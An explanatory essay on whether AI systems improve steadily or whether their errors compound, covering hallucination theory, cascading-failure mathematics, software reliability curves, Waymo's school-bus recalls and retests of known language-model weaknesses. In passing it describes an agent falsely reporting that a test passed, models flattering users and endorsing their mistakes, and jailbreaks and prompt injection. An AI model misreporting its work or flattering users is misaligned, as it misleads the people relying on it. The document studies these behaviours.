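# Do AI systems improve steadily as faults are fixed, or can their errors compound?

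## Two expectations about how AI errors change over time

People disagree about whether artificial intelligence systems that write text, answer questions and produce computer code will make fewer mistakes as the technology develops. Many expect AI to improve as earlier machines did. Engineers would find and remove faults, as they do up to a point in ordinary software, and each version would fail less often than the last. Others hold that errors result from the design of these systems and can cause further errors, making some uses, products or even later generations of models worse.

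Most of the dispute concerns language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or part of a word ("walked" may split into "walk" and "ed"). An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many actions towards a goal. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation of a court case that never took place.

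Engineers also distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a system, from a failure, which is an occasion when the system does the wrong thing. A wrong formula in a payroll program is a fault, and it may be there for years before an unusual payslip triggers a failure. The distinction fits language models poorly because a false answer usually doesn't come from a single line of code that somebody could correct. What counts as a failure also depends on how the system is used. Jasper AI's customers use language models to write marketing pitches, and its president, Shane Orlick, called hallucinations "an added bonus" in Fortune (2023) because they gave customers new ideas.

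Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and reliability is how consistently it does it. A model that solves a very hard problem on one attempt in three is capable but unreliable.

### The case for steady improvement

In a book from early 2024, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about working with AI, told readers, "This is the worst AI you will ever use." Thirty months later, in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) called the remark "literally true at every moment since". OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the world when Mollick wrote the book. By October 2026, 180 models were better than GPT-4 had been at its release, and nineteen of them could run on a modern smartphone. The cost of one correct answer on an exam that regularly stumps graduate students had dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

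Mollick also cites the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, which is eight doublings. METR, which made the measurements, then said its methods could no longer measure the best models accurately.

Mollick's remark should stay true because customers can keep using an old model if a new one turns out worse. The best model on offer should therefore never decline as long as old models stay on sale. A particular product can still get worse, however, because its maker may replace the model inside it. A horizon at 50% success also measures capability, and an agent with a 17-hour horizon still fails half of its 17-hour tasks. Mollick does not claim that progress is uniform. In Mollick's judgement, AI has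 stayed "stubbornly weak" at long-form writing while its mathematics went from terrible to superhuman, and the web page for Mollick (2026), *Co-Existence*, describes the frontier of ability as growing, "but not evenly".

The history of speech recognition does not fit either expectation well. Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* being one of many specialists in the 1990s who thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and who went on thinking so for decades. Such dialogue did become possible, but it took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology" rather than gradual repairs to one design.

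### The case that errors come with the design

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over* that hallucinations are "absolutely core to how LLMs work" (an LLM is a large language model). If only Google's Gemini hallucinated, the cause might be a bug in Gemini, but models from Mistral, Meta and xAI hallucinate too. By November 2026 Marcus had softened this position somewhat. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still complains of poor reliability but accepts that one could argue things are improving, and mainly doubts whether they will improve fast enough to justify the money invested.

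People who sell AI sometimes agree with the diagnosis. Willy Seyama, founder of the start-up Orkestra, said in a talk that false claims are "not a bug that a future update is able to remove" (Malinga, 2026, *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations*). *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more philosophical version, attributing the problem to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer relates tokens to other tokens and has no access to the world they describe, so it produces coherent text whether or not the text is true.

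The most exact version is a theorem in *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025). For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a transformer performs roughly N² × d operations, however hard the question. Sikka and Sikka tested a small Llama model on 17-token inputs and counted 109,243,372,873 operations each time, whether the prompt concerned renewable energy or an algebra puzzle. A 1965 theorem guarantees that some tasks need more steps than a transformer performs on them. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a task whose number of required steps grows with the cube of its size or faster.

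They extend the argument to checking. Suppose one agent proposes a route through 20 cities as the shortest, and another has to confirm that no shorter one exists. Without shortcuts, the second agent must compare about 10¹⁷ routes, which is also beyond its limit. Agents therefore cannot, in general, verify each other's work on such tasks.

It is less clear how much this implies about everyday errors. A model that writes out its reasoning performs more computation with every token it adds, and an agent can write an ordinary program and run it. Sikka and Sikka answer that each reasoning step has the same limit and that models are allowed far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, though they accept that combined systems can do more than a single model. They also define hallucination broadly enough to include a correct answer that the model reached without really carrying out the computation.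 A model can also avoid stating anything false by replying that the problem is too hard for it.

A middle position is based on that last possibility, abstention, where a model says it does not know instead of answering. heise's *OpenAI Paper* quotes OpenAI's view that accuracy "will never reach 100 percent", since some questions have no available answer, but that better scoring rules could discourage models from guessing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title and cautions against drawing practical conclusions directly from impossibility theorems. A proof that every model must get some question wrong does not establish how often people ask such questions.

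An error compounds only if it makes later errors more likely or larger, so an error rate can be built into a system without getting worse. If a six counts as an error, a fair die has an error rate of one in six that no repair will change, but its thousandth throw is no more likely to be an error than its first.

### Five places where an error can carry forward

An error can do this in at least five places, and evidence about one of them may tell us little about another.

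- Within one task: a model's own output becomes part of the input for its next token, so a wrong figure near the start of a financial analysis can spoil every calculation after it.
- From release to release: a company trains a new version to be more agreeable, the new version begins to endorse users' mistakes, and the next version inherits the habit.
- In stored code: an agent writes a function that mishandles dates, and later agents copy it into other parts of the program.
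- Between agents: one agent reports that a test passed when it failed, and three others build on the report.
- In training data: a model invents a historical quotation, websites repeat it, and a later model learns it as fact.

### Error rates and error totals

The number of errors can also rise without any compounding, if use grows faster than the error rate per use falls. *Is AI lying to us?* (Kaiser, 2026) reports that ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 900 million in 2026. If each person asks as many questions as before, the error rate has to fall to a ninth of its old level to keep the number of wrong answers constant. If it fell from 9% to 3%, which would be a considerable engineering success, the number of wrong answers would still triple.

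Lawyers' use of AI is a real example, but one that is hard to interpret. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Google model hallucinated at a rate of 4.2% on a test of factual questions, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of them right. The same article cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over a filing with 15 nonexistent cases. The court figures are good evidence that the harm has spread but poor evidence that models have deteriorated, because the filings came from older models, a running count can only rise, and people may be searching harder for offenders.

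Reliability may also change how people behave. In Malinga's report, Seyama warned about people surrendering their thinking to AI. Someone who has received forty correct answers in a row has less reason to check the forty-first, and an unchecked error can spread further.

### The amplification factor

A little arithmetic covers both expectations. Let the amplification factor, m, be the average number of further errors that one error causes before somebody or something corrects it. One error then leads to m more on average, those lead to m² more, and so on. Counting the original error, the expected total is

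1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), when m is below 1.

At m = 0.5, one error becomes 2 in all. At m = 0.9 it becomes 10, and at m = 0.99 it becomes 100, so small changes in m have a large effect near 1. At m = 1, each round brings as many errors as the one before, and the expected total grows without limit. Above 1, each round brings more errors than the last. With m = 1.2, one error becomes about 32 in all after ten rounds.

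Mathematicians call this a branching process, and engineers use it to model cascading power failures, in which the loss of one transmission line leads to the loss of others. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman used a Poisson branching process, in which the number of new failures from each old one varies randomly around an average. They found a critical point at which very large cascades become far more likely than if lines failed independently. Because of this randomness, about 69% of chains in a Poisson process die out by themselves when each error causes an average of 1.2 new ones (m = 1.2), so a person who followed only a few chains could easily see nothing alarming.

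*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) measures the factor for real power lines by dividing the number of "child" outages by the number of "parent" outages. The result is 0.28, which by the formula makes about 1.4 outages for each initial one. Even with a factor this low, cascading roughly doubled the chance of more than one outage in the same data and raised the chance of more than five about tenfold.

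The formula simplifies by holding m constant. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) lets it vary between components and between successive generations of outages, because some lines matter more than others. The variation is probably wider in AI. A checker is anything outside the AI model that tests whether its output is right, such as a test suite. A bug may have an m close to zero if a checker catches it within minutes, but the same bug may spread for months in code that nobody tests. Recovery, in which an agent notices and repairs its own earlier error during a task, also lowers m. Even when m is above 1, growth eventually stops because a real system has a limited number of things that can break. Applying the formula to AI is also an analogy, so the value of m for power lines can't be used to estimate its value for agents.

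With that caution, if people use a system U times and a fresh error arises in a share r of those uses, the expected number of errors is U × r/(1 − m). Suppose engineers cut r from 4% to 1%, while longer tasks and lighter supervision raise m from 0.5 to 0.9. Total errors per hundred uses then rise from 8 to 10, even though fresh errors have fallen by three quarters. Mollick's figures are only indirect evidence about r, since they measure capability. Marcus's argument implies that r cannot fall below some level. Of the arguments above, only Sikka and Sikka's claim that agents often cannot check each other directly concerns m.

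### What observations would favour each expectation

If AI systems improve steadily, r should keep falling from version to version, and weaknesses that have been fixed should not return. A harder condition to meet is that m must also stay well below 1 as people give agents longer tasks with fewer human checks. Evidence for the compounding view would include agents doing worse after their own mistakes than after somebody else's correct work, code becoming harder to repair the more of it AI has written, or later models losing accuracy because they learned from the output of earlier ones. An m close to 1 in any of the five places would be a serious warning there, even if benchmark scores were rising.

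Power engineers have shown how one might measure it. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) introduces a statistic for how far failures propagate and tests it on simulated blackouts. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimates propagation from a utility's records. For AI, the equivalent would be to log errors, trace each to the parent error that caused it, and divide the number of child errors by the number of parent errors. This is harder for AI than for a grid because a line outage is unmistakable and happens at a known time, while a wrong assumption in an agent's plan may look sound until somebody acts on it.

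## How removing faults makes software more reliable, and where it stops

Since the 1970s, software engineers have modeled mathematically how a system's failure rate falls as they find and remove its faults, a fall they call reliability growth. They fit curves to past failures to predict how many are still to come. These predictions tend to be accurate over months but less accurate over much longer periods. They also depend on assumptions that a trained AI system may not meet.

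### The basic curve

*Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) compares a model of software failures with real failure data, and many later models build on that model. In the model, a program contains *a* faults when testing starts, each fault has the same small chance *b* of causing a failure in any week, and programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. The expected number of failures in a week is *b* times the number of faults that remain. As programmers remove faults, the program fails less often, so testers find the remaining faults more slowly.

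Working this out over time gives two formulas, in which e is about 2.718:

expected faults found by week t = a(1 − e^(−bt))

expected failures per week at week t = abe^(−bt)

A program with 100 faults and b = 0.05 starts at 5 failures a week. After 20 weeks the testers have found 63 faults and the rate has dropped to about 1.8 a week. They find only 23 more faults in the next 20 weeks, and about 9 in the 20 weeks after that. The failure rate halves every 14 weeks, and after about 92 weeks one fault remains. These figures are averages. Goel and Okumoto treat failures as random events whose average rate declines, so a good week may follow a bad one by luck.

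Other researchers have changed the shape of the curve in many ways. Huang, Lyu and Kuo, in *A Unified Scheme of Some Nonhomogenous Poisson Process Models*, derived several of the rival models from one general scheme by taking different kinds of average. Having more models has not settled the practical problem. The blog post *Good enough reliability models* (2024) calls good enough models "still an unknown".

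### Why the last faults take so long

Some faults cause failures far more often than others, although the basic curve treats them all as equally likely to do so. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM, examined faults in nine large software products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure on a single machine only once in around 5,000 years, on average. Only about 2% caused failures as often as once every five years. Adams could estimate such long intervals because many customers were running the same products at once. With 10,000 machines in use, a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on each machine will cause one somewhere about twice a year.

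If every repair works, a program that began with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after t weeks. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ per week is still there after t weeks with probability e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. Frequent faults add little because programmers have probably removed them by then, and very rare ones add little because they seldom cause failures. A fault adds the most when λ = 1/t, and it then adds 1/(et), so N faults together add at most N/(et).

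For 100 faults at week 20, this limit is 1.8 failures a week, the same as in the example, because the example's b of 0.05 equals 1/20. At week 200, the basic curve predicts about one failure every 85 years, while the limit is one every five or six weeks. A real program with a mixture of common and rare faults will be in between. If it is near the limit, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as much use.

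### When a repair adds a fault

Fixing a defect can also introduce another. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, put the chance of this at 20% to 50% in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The programmer, often a junior who didn't write the original code, usually repairs the obvious local problem and overlooks effects elsewhere. Brooks described the process as "two steps forward and one step back".

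Other estimates are lower. A blog post on software maintenance, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who put the figure at roughly 7%, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. The post also discusses *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a study of large operating systems that found about 15% to 25% of the fixes were incorrect. This is a slightly different measure, since an incorrect fix may leave the old fault in place without adding a new one.

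Let p be the average number of new faults that a repair introduces. These add up in the same way as errors under the amplification factor, so the total number of faults is a/(1 − p). At p = 0.2 programmers have to remove 125 faults instead of 100, and at p = 0.5 they have to remove 200. The failure rate also falls more slowly, as abe^(−b(1−p)t), because each repair now reduces the number of faults by only 1 − p on average. For the program in the example:

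| New faults per repair (p) | Total faults to remove | Failures per week after 20 weeks | Failures per week after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.07 | 108 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Even at Brooks's most pessimistic figure, the program keeps improving. But repairing one of Adams's rare faults can do more harm than good, because removing it gains so little. If a fault causes one failure every 5,000 years on a given machine, repairing it prevents 0.0002 failures a year. Suppose that 7% of repairs add a fault and that 2% of new faults cause a failure every five years. The repair then adds, on average, at least 0.07 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00028 failures a year, which is more than it prevents. This calculation assumes that new faults resemble old ones, but it helps explain why Adams advised against installing most fixes before a customer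 had met the problem.

p also does not have to stay constant. Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman studied successive releases of a large operating system. Brooks reports that they found the number of modules, or separate parts of the program, grew linearly, while the number of modules affected by each release grew exponentially. Belady and Lehman blamed the repairs, which gradually destroyed the order of the original design. If successive changes affect more and more of the program, p should rise, and at p = 1 the average repair would create as many faults as it removed. Programmers can lower p by reorganising old code and running automatic tests after every change. The study supports the view that large programs tend to decay unless engineers work to prevent it, but it does not show that decay is inevitable.

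### Why engineers cannot debug a trained network line by line

All these calculations assume that faults are separate, that programmers can locate them and remove one without disturbing anything else (p allows for some failures here), and that people keep using the program in the same way. Ordinary software roughly meets these conditions, but neural networks, the kind of learned system inside language models and driverless cars, meet them less well.

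A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a prediction of where a cyclist will go. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. To change what the network does, engineers usually train it again on more or different examples.

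Faults in a neural network are rarely separate, because the same weights contribute to many outputs. In a payroll program, the line that rounds a tax payment is independent of the line that prints the date. In a network, two failures that look unrelated may have a common cause, and one failure may come from small errors in millions of weights.

That also makes a fault hard to locate. Engineers can collect the images the network gets wrong, but the errors may not come from a single defect. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to particular patterns of activity inside a network and change those patterns directly, but they are still far from reading a network as a programmer reads code.

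A toy example shows why it's difficult to fix one fault without causing another. A car stops when the redness of a light, multiplied by a weight w, is more than 1, and training has set w to 1. A school bus's lights have a redness of 0.8, so the car drives past. Raising w to 1.3 gives 1.04, and the car stops. But a shop sign with a redness of 0.9 now scores 1.17, so the car stops for that too. A real network has enough weights to tell the two apart, but training will only push it to do so if the examples include shop signs. Otherwise the new version may have a regression, which is something it does worse than the previous version.

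The assumption about use is a problem for every kind of software. *Software Reliability Theory* gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability of running without failure for a specified period "in a specified environment", so a figure from one environment may not apply in another. Learned systems tend to move into new environments because they improve. People give harder work to a better language model, and a robotaxi company that does well in one city expands to another.

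Retraining has an advantage over repairing code one line at a time. In the Goel–Okumoto model, programmers remove only faults that have already caused a failure, whereas training a network on a million extra street scenes may also correct mistakes that nobody has noticed. The network's failure rate can therefore fall quickly. But engineers have less reason to assume that a particular weakness will stay fixed than they do with line-by-line repairs, so they rerun old test cases on each new version. They can also put ordinary code around the network, such as a fixed rule about stop signs, and debug that code in the usual way.

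### Waymo's cars and school buses

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, runs enough cars for rare failures to become visible. Its system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025). In December 2025 Waymo claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and a twelvefold reduction in those involving pedestrians, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) also reports the pedestrian figure. These are the company's own averages across all its driving, and its cars may still do worse than people in one situation.

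American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. After the release, the system sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it on. The failure is hard to describe as one separate fault because it came from the combination of the existing feature and the new prediction method.

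Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles. A trial of 100,000 ordinary miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing at least one. Citations miss violations that nobody records, but this rate illustrates how a fault can be too rare for a modest test to catch and still appear every few days in a large fleet.

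Waymo's repair took more than one attempt. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after video emerged of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. A Waymo spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company had "already developed and implemented improvements" and would add more in its next release. Waymo installed a further update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025).

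Reports differ on how many of the 19 violations came after the repair. TechCrunch writes that at least five followed the update of 17 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the five followed Waymo's 5 November letter about updates, when some cars would still have had the old software. The earlier date seems more likely, because the later one leaves only three days for five violations. There is less doubt about a 20th citation by 1 December, reported in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

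In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. The recall brought no new software, because Waymo gave the November update as the remedy. Violations continued in January, by which time the Austin district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). The Verge Today (2026) describes one on 19 January in which a car passed children waiting to cross and board.

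At least one of the January cases had a different immediate cause, a mistake by a remote worker who was there to check. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the case. On 12 January a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Better predictions might have made the car's question unnecessary.

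Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on driverless vehicles for about 30 years, doubts Waymo's account of the fault. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the cars do not visibly stop or even slow down, which the recall report's explanation does not cover. He speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network handles most of the path from sensors to steering. He thinks such systems improve ordinary driving but are "unruly" when engineers try to clean up unusual cases. He also argues that most of the 100 million miles are weak evidence about the current software, because Waymo drove them with earlier versions. The August release supports that point, since it introduced a failure that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

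Koopman's comparison with human drivers is weaker. Austin had recorded 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, against what Koopman estimates as roughly 1 for every 100 human drivers. But a robotaxi drives for much more of the day than a private car and meets more buses, so violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure. Koopman also quotes a more informative police figure, that about 98% of the people who received a school-bus ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run similar software, so a repair can reach the whole fleet within days, but if it is incomplete, every car still has the same weakness.

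On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after the November 2025 software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses that the inquiry is not a finding that the update failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

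The update could have greatly reduced violations even though most of them came after it. The August software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If violations per week had fallen by half, most would still have come after the update. If Waymo's statement is complete, several months of term time also passed without a citation, which would be good evidence that later changes worked. The November update clearly didn't solve the problem by itself, and the regulator has not yet determined why.

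Waymo filed another recall in November, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It had no final repair at the time, so it took the cars off freeways, which prevents the failure without removing the fault. In January, Koopman had asked Waymo to take the same approach to school buses, keeping its cars away from them until it could prove to school districts that it had solved the problem. Claims Journal carried reports in October that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car drives as much as before, failures per mile will have to fall by 80% to keep the total number of failures constant.

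## How capability and known weaknesses have changed from model to model

Waymo's school-bus fault concerned one company's software. Language models provide broader evidence, because researchers have published many of their weaknesses and can run the same tests on later models. If AI improves as ordinary software does, these weaknesses should fade from one model to the next and not come back. Most of the weaknesses that researchers have retested did fade, but a few grew, and some returned after nearly disappearing in earlier models.

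### Capability has grown faster than most people forecast

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

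The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the failure rate had fallen by only about two fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The change in the failure rate is closer to what a client would notice, although the sixteenfold rise is a correct description of the gain in capability.

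In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most forecasters had expected less progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

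Some detailed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a group of forecasters described year by year how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. These forecasts are mostly about capability, so they are weak evidence about reliability.

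### Fifty published findings, tested again

The most direct evidence about weaknesses comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, by Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and calculated e, the fraction of the original effect that remained on 30 September 2026. They count a finding as expired if e is 0.2 or less.

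| Verdict | Findings | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, arithmetic in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of long documents, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Reversing a learned fact, combining two facts, following instructions over several turns, social biases, inventing names of software packages, jailbreaks |
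| Persisting | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | AI judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Several earlier findings about models' weaknesses now hold less strongly. One concerns the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to work out that B is A. Another concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Models also remain somewhat open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

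Most of the weaknesses that newer models no longer show involve questions with a right answer. Developers can check automatically whether a model counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly and reward it during training, but they have no answer key for how warmly it should praise an essay. This may be why preferences and judgements have changed less. There are exceptions. Newer models have largely stopped leaking private details from meeting summaries, and they no longer decline to answer much more often in Arabic than in English. An earlier preference for abstracts written by AI has reversed.

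The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025. Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives their average lifetime as about 16 months. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average seems to cover only findings that expired. The other 28 had not expired by September 2026, and some may never expire, so the average for all 50 must be longer.

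### What happened to invented citations

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rarely invented a citation, although some models still do. In a commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate of fake citations among the best models as at or near zero.

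This is a much larger improvement than the "expired" label requires. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding would have counted as expired even if models still invented one citation in nine, which is far too many for a lawyer or a doctor. Other weaknesses labeled "expired" may therefore still be too common to ignore.

Invented citations are also still common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. They were especially frequent in fields that had taken up AI quickly. As with the court filings, this does not contradict the retest, because the errors came from older models and a growing number of users. If the improvement carries over to ordinary use and outpaces the growth in users, the count should fall in papers from 2026 and 2027.

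### How much of the decline is real

Striking results tend to shrink when a study is repeated, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose that a bias shifts a model's answers by 10 percentage points, that small studies typically miss the true figure by 10 points in either direction, and that only results above 20 points attract attention. Those results would average about 25 points. A perfect retest of the same model would measure 10 points, or 40% of the published effect, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

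In this example e falls to 0.4, so the finding looks weakened but not expired. This kind of shrinkage is therefore a bigger concern for the 17 weakened findings than for the 22 expired ones, and it can hardly explain a fall from 55% to almost nothing. It would also cause only one drop, between the original paper and the retest. If an effect keeps falling from the 2024 models to the 2026 models, the models themselves have probably changed.

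The clearest check would be to repeat each test on the model used in the original paper, but developers withdraw old models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 56,359 mentions of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer, and found that only 14% gave the exact version. The number of papers citing models that developers had marked for retirement almost tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

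Developers may also have fixed these weaknesses partly because they were well known. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". Developers are more likely to know about a widely cited weakness than an obscure one, so 44% is probably too high an estimate for weaknesses in general. They fix the weakness if they train a model to count letters in any word, but if they train it on "strawberry", they mostly just improve its answer to that test question.

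In one experiment, newer models stopped favoring the answer a user wanted, but the improvement was narrow because they began to resist the user instead of becoming neutral. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models about choices with no right answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Some prompts put the question neutrally, and others ended by seeking agreement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Early GPT models agreed 4 percentage points more often when the prompt included "right?", while late ones agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from 7 points more to 32 points less.

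When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than when asked the neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points. Anyone who tested only "right?" would have concluded that newer models were no longer sycophantic. Parikh acknowledges that "maybe?" also makes the claim more modest and so easier to accept, which may account for part of the difference.

Other scenes provide evidence of real improvement. When users insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 or begged for a backdated doctor's note, the oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Parikh warns that public tests may enter training data and that newer models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison can't show what caused the change.

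Retesting a newer model with the original prompts can make it look worse than it is. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts had changed within months, which many readers took as decline. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost capability, although users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

Slow publication also makes AI look weaker. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analysed 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model had been out for 474 days, nearly 16 months, when the publication testing it appeared. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper in PLOS One reporting that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The AI was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two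 years earlier. People who rely on journals will therefore often read about weaknesses that the best models no longer have.

### A dip between the first and last versions

A weakness may also grow before it shrinks. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tracked the security of AI-written code through three successive versions from each of seven model families. Two are made by Google and OpenAI, and the other five, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In total, 32 models attempted each of 119 short programming tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers checked whether each program did its job, then attacked it with an input designed to exploit a typical security mistake.

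In every family, the newest flagship (the largest and most capable model) wrote programs that both worked and survived the attack more often than the family's first flagship did. But the newest flagships still wrote programs that worked but were insecure, at rates ranging from 13% of single attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's flagship models went from writing working code on 69% of attempts to 94%, while the share of attempts that produced working but insecure code fell only from about 31% to 28%. As a share of working programs, insecure ones fell further, from roughly 45% to 30%. A developer who accepts any program that works will therefore still get nearly as many insecure programs per hundred requests.

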